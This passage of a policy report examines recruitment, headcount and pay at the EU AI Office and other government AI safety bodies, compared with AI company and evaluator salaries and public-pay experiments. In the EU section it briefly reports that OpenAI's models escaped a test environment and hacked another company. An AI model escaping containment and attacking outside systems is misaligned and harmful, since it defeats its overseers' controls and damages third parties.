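The nationality rule further reduces the number of candidates. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says the pool of European AI specialists is very small and that many of them prefer the United States or European cities other than Brussels. There is also informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which Baneth attributes to political preference rather than a fixed quota.

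The office still recruited 27 technology specialists in its two hiring rounds in 2024. Its safety unit hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. At least two people moved the other way in 2025.

Senior posts took longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

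The search for a lead scientific adviser went on even longer. The adviser guides the office's scientific work, especially its testing of general-purpose models. Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still empty in May 2025, although dozens of people had applied by the December 2024 deadline. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel criticised the idea of appointing an internal official and urged the Commission to invite leading scientists to apply. They argued that a weak appointment would make it harder to recruit other staff.

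In early August 2026, about 20 months after applications closed, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named an outside scientist, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. He studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Dozens of people applied, so a lack of interest alone does not explain the delay. The applicants may not have been good enough, or the Commission may have been slow to choose.

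### Headcount since 2024

| Date | Whole office | Staff on the AI Act or model safety |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (plan) | About 100 | – |
| May 2024 (plan) | Over 140 | – |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | Over 125 | – |
| Mid-2026 | Over 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit |
| August 2026 | – | 71 in the compliance and safety units together |

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened in June 2024. It took about two years to reach that number. In autumn 2025 the office planned to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. The later figure of "more than 140" suggests that it hired fewer people than planned or lost staff almost as fast as it hired them.

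The total also overstates its capacity for enforcement, because four of its six units do other work, such as supporting AI research and promoting AI in health care. The safety unit is the closest counterpart to the national institutes. Stan puts its staff at 36 in late July 2026, slightly below the Commission's figure, some of whom are not technical. The unit was probably about the same size as the US centre and less than half the size of the British technical team.

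Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the AI Act, supplied the December 2024 figures. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), he asked for over 200 staff in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. The units had about a third of that number when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's lower target of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

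In mid-2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answered a Polish MEP's question about the office's technical capacity. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helped. Her answer is reasonable on the staff's skills, but it does not show that 40 people are enough.

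*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss was still unhappy with enforcement that autumn. More staff would not have solved every problem. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another company in July, the Commission's powers were unclear, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

### Posts and money

In February 2024 the Commission told member states that it planned to bring in 80 people for its AI Office and transfer 20 from its own departments. Euronews (2024) reported that it expected no extra money from the EU's long-term budget. From the start, the office therefore had to compete with the Commission's existing programmes for funds.

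In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act that would make the AI Office responsible for many more AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms. It estimated that this work would need 53 full-time staff, of whom 15 could come from the office's existing staff and 38 would be new.

All 38 would apparently be contract agents or seconded national experts, since the five officials in the plan were already on staff. Cost helps explain this, because the Commission budgeted about €188,000 a year for each official but only €101,000 for each contract agent or seconded expert. At the lower rate, the 38 would cost about €3.8 million a year, a small sum for the Commission.

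Limits on posts probably matter as much as money. According to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*, the Commission says an earlier 5% staff cut left it short of people for urgent tasks. It has asked for 2,500 more full-time staff across EU bodies in the first three years of the 2028–2034 budget, citing a shortage of experts in AI and IT security. Contract agents do not need one of the permanent posts that EU lawmakers limit each year, which gives managers another reason to use them.

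The new staff will arrive late. The November plan included half a year's pay for them in 2026, but the Commission did not advertise the jobs until July, a month before enforcement began. The call covers about 40 contract jobs in 2027, and the Commission may adjust, postpone or cancel recruitment depending on the budget. Some of the jobs are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the Commission does not say how many are for technology specialists.

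Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that all 40 jobs are in the compliance and safety units. If the Commission fills them and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, still far fewer than Voss wanted. The units will also have more AI systems to supervise, so the expansion may do little to improve the testing of frontier models.

### Outside contractors and the scientific panel

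The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The Commission said in an official answer that it has also invited companies to bid for AI safety contracts, including one for testing the safety and security of AI agents. Contractors can set their own salaries and hire non-EU citizens, so this route avoids both the pay grid and the nationality rule.

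As in South Korea, though, a contractor may assess AI companies leniently if they are also its customers. Only the Commission can fine a model provider, so its staff must understand a contractor's tests well enough to defend them against the provider's experts. Lawfare also warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

The 60 independent experts on the scientific panel serve as advisers for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission sought members in mid-2025 and announced the panel in June 2026, so filling even these part-time roles took about a year.

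The panel's 60 experts have other jobs, so comparing their number with the safety unit's headcount would overstate their capacity. If each gave the panel 20 days a year, their combined work would equal that of five or six full-time employees.

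## What AI companies pay, and what higher public pay achieves

Members of the EU's scientific panel keep their other jobs, so they do not have to live on a Commission salary. A full-time engineer at the Commission has to live on that salary and will compare it with what AI companies offer.

### Salaries and shares at AI companies

The company job closest to the British institute's work is probably alignment research, which studies how to make AI models behave as their makers intend. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000 in February. Engineers who train models can earn more. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* lists a base salary of £250,000 to £435,000, and the range in its *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* reaches £630,000. Full-time staff at Anthropic also receive shares.

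Anthropic sponsors visas, so its London salaries also matter to engineers in Tokyo or Seoul who are willing to move. £250,000 is about ¥50 million or ₩459 million at the exchange rates implied by the Japanese and Korean budget figures. That is roughly three-quarters of what Naver's chief executive earned in 2023, excluding bonuses.

Shares are harder to value than salaries, but they can be worth much more. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Fortune (2026). *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) calculates from the company's prospectus that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month. That is about $1.28 million a year. Both averages cover all staff, including a few people with very large packages, so a mid-level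 engineer would probably receive less.

Employees' accumulated holdings are larger still. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held shares worth an average of about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore 2026). At least 400 early recruits held $100 million or more. If that average includes the seven cofounders, who have about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million. These holdings reflect several years of rising share prices, and new hires cannot count on the same growth.

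### Evaluators outside government

Some private organisations test AI models for dangerous behaviour, as the government institutes do. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, near San Francisco, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Its 2026 job listings offer technical staff a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116, and it says it would consider paying exceptional researchers much more (METR, 2026). METR's *Careers* page says its base salaries are competitive with what the top AI companies pay, but the listed benefits do not include shares.

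METR's pay is rising quickly. In late 2025 it advertised $250,000 to $450,000 for people leading a line of research, a job it has since merged into its general research role. The merged role's minimum is 14% higher and its maximum 12% higher. Over roughly the same period, the US federal pay ceiling rose by 1% and the British institute's top technical package did not rise.

Evaluators in London earn less. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users, offered £100,000 to £200,000 in its advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025). A later advert, *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, offers the same range plus shares. Apollo can give staff a stake in its growth, which METR cannot, because Apollo is not a non-profit. An Apollo advert for a legal job describes governance suited to a "venture-backed public benefit" company.

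| Employer and job | Place | Salary before shares | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, Level 4 engineer | London | £85,000–95,000 | No |
| Apollo Research, research scientist or engineer | London or San Francisco | £100,000–200,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, alignment research | London | £250,000–270,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, training models | London | £250,000–435,000 | Yes |
| US centre, Band IV | San Francisco | $133,060–197,200 | No |
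| METR, technical staff | Berkeley | $285,548–503,116 | None listed |

METR is the most useful comparison for the US centre because it does similar work and its staff can't expect to get rich from company shares. Its minimum salary is 45% above the federal ceiling. The House bill would allow special pay of up to about $290,000 for 15 experts, barely more than that minimum. METR can also probably sponsor visas for foreign researchers, whom the US centre cannot employ.

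### What one engineer gives up

An engineer in London choosing between the top of Level 4 at the institute and the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment research would earn £155,000 a year more at Anthropic, or 2.6 times as much. Tax would roughly halve the gap. Leaving pensions aside, she would take home about £144,000 at Anthropic and £66,000 at the institute. The institute would also pay about £13,700 a year into her pension, but Anthropic would give her shares.

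Two years at the institute, the usual length of an exception appointment, would therefore cost her £310,000 in salary before tax, plus the shares. If her alternative were Apollo, the institute's offer could be only £5,000 below Apollo's starting salary. The British pay scale is far below what the richest AI companies pay but fairly close to the lower end of what a specialist evaluator like Apollo pays.

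Her counterpart in San Francisco could earn at most $197,200 at the US centre. At METR's minimum salary, she would earn $88,348 more each year, or about $177,000 more over two years. She might not qualify, because METR asks for at least eight years' experience for an infrastructure job with the same minimum salary. An AI company could offer her even more, about $394,000 including shares, based on FAS's estimate for new PhDs.

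Matching company salaries would be expensive but conceivable for Britain. Paying 100 technical staff £250,000 each instead of £95,000 would cost an extra £15.5 million a year, about a quarter of the institute's average annual budget before October's increase. Britain could not match the shares that companies offer. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend £240 million, the institute's original four-year budget, on its own staff in about two and a half weeks.

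### Experiments on public pay

Higher pay should attract more applicants, but governments also want to know whether the extra applicants are any good. Some officials worry that people who come for the money will care less about the public.

In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi tested how pay affects recruitment, working with the Mexican government during a drive to hire local development workers. The government advertised the same job at 5,000 pesos a month at some randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the rest. Applicants took tests of intellectual ability, personality and motivation. The researchers then randomised the job offers, which let them separate the effect of pay on applications from its effect on acceptances. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* gives the sample as 1,920 people in 106 localities.

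The higher salary attracted abler applicants, and Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that these applicants were less motivated to serve the public. More people also accepted the job. The researchers estimated a labour supply elasticity of about 2, meaning a 1% rise in pay brings in roughly 2% more people willing to take the job. Candidates were much less likely to accept posts that were far away or in worse-off municipalities, but higher pay partly made up for this.

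This estimate helps show when an institute should raise pay. Suppose it has money for 40 engineers, but only 20 suitable people will accept its salary. With an elasticity of 2, a 26% raise would increase the number willing to accept to about 32. If the full cost of an engineer rose in proportion, the budget would also pay for about 32. The institute would gain 12 engineers, but any further raise would reduce the number it could employ.

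An institute that could already fill all 40 jobs would lose eight engineers by giving the same raise. It might still benefit if the remaining 32 were much better, so the raise's effect on quality matters as much as its effect on numbers.

A study in Zambia looked at quality more closely. The health ministry was recruiting for a new community health job. Oriana Bandiera, one of the economists, told the American Economic Association (AEA) that the ministry's director of research wanted to know whether offering a career would attract people with less sense of community. Recruitment posters emphasised promotion within the ministry in some districts and service to the community in others. Everyone hired got the same conditions, so any difference in performance came from who had applied rather than from what the job offered.

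Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, found that the career posters attracted applicants who cared less about helping others on average, but only among the less talented applicants. The additional talented applicants were just as public-spirited, and they were the ones the government hired. They made 29% more household visits than recruits from the other districts, and fewer children in their areas were underweight.

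The Zambian study varied career prospects rather than salary, so it supports better promotion routes more directly than higher pay. Its result also depended on the government choosing well among the applicants. An institute with demanding interviews can probably choose well too, but one that hires whoever is available might end up with the less talented applicants attracted by the career prospects.

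Evidence from Uganda is less encouraging. The economist Erika Deserranno studied recruitment for a new village health job that applicants knew little about, and varied how much pay they expected. Higher expected pay attracted more applicants but put off some of the most socially motivated, who took it as a sign that the job did less for the community. Socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better. Higher pay would probably put off fewer such people at an AI institute, because most candidates already know what it does and few would take a £170,000 salary as a sign that testing whether models can help with biological weapons is unimportant.

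### Applying the results to AI specialists

The Mexican estimate can't be applied directly to the US centre, where it would imply that raising pay from the federal ceiling to $290,000, an increase of 47%, would more than double the number of people willing to work there. Both Mexican salaries were good by local standards, so the higher one could beat most of an applicant's other options. But a 26% raise would take a Level 4 engineer from £95,000 to about £120,000, still less than half of Anthropic's minimum.

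People who mainly want money would refuse the public job with or without the raise. The raise would matter to people who want the job but cannot quite afford to take it, such as an engineer with a child and a London mortgage. An experiment in rural Mexico cannot show how many such people there are. If there are many, a modest raise could work very well even though it leaves most of the pay gap.

The small number of specialists also limits what higher pay can achieve. A Mexican development programme could hire more people without other employers noticing, but an AI company about to lose a valued researcher to an institute can offer her more to stay. Institutes also recruit from one another, as the EU's AI Office did when it hired Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. If Britain raised its pay, some of the new staff might come from the AI Office, which would help the British institute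 without increasing the total number of testers working for governments.

The finding about motivation applies to AI safety institutes better than the elasticity does. In both Mexico and Zambia, governments improved the offer without hiring less public-spirited people. These experiments therefore give little support to ministers who resist higher pay on the grounds that it would attract the wrong sort of engineer. Cost and fairness to other civil servants are better reasons for restraint.

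### Reasons to accept less

Britain's AI Security Institute cannot match company pay, so it instead promises technical staff early access to unreleased models, ample computing power, opportunities to publish and freedom from "product pressure".

Access to models gives the institute an advantage over most other governments. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, The New York Times reported. The advantage over private employers is smaller. The job described in Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) also involves testing unreleased models before almost anyone else. Researchers at AI companies can see more than the institute's staff, who are not told how the leading models were trained.

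Freedom to publish also has limits. The institute publishes research but shares much of its work only with certain companies and government agencies. It can still offer more freedom to publish than the US centre, which no longer publishes its model assessments.

A sense of mission is a strong attraction, but public institutes are not the only employers that offer it. METR describes itself as mission-driven, and Fore reports that Anthropic has tried harder to hire people motivated by the work rather than the money. A researcher who wants to make AI safer does not have to accept a public salary, as people who want to serve the public do in many other professions. She can earn at least £250,000 doing that work at Anthropic, though her employer would also be building the models.

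A government can more convincingly offer influence and independence. The institute's staff work with the prime minister's AI adviser and national security officials, and do not depend on AI companies for their wages. They can also get responsibility early. Xander Davies, the American team leader, was 25 when The New York Times profiled him, and he had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. A larger salary might not have persuaded him to go elsewhere.

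Accounts like his come from people who accepted the job. Several of them described their work as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they accepted the lower pay partly because it was temporary. The institute's careers page quotes two scientists praising the work, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal. Both have since left their posts there, and a recruitment page is unlikely to explain why. Candidates who declined an offer and engineers who left before their terms ended would be much better sources.

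Anthropic's stock market listing may make it easier for some people to accept a public salary. Someone with the average holding could have sold about $4.4 million of shares on the first day, which is more than 20 years of the British institute's top technical salary of £145,000 before tax. But employees other than the founders could sell only 10% of their shares that day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. A recruit who left for an institute in early 2027 would still own most of her shares, so she might have to avoid testing Anthropic's models and those of its competitors.

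Institutes could learn more about these motives cheaply by copying the Zambian design. They could run two adverts with the same salary and terms, one emphasising public service and the other the career a recruit could have afterwards. They could then compare the applicants' skills and, more usefully, how many of the best applicants accepted a job offer.
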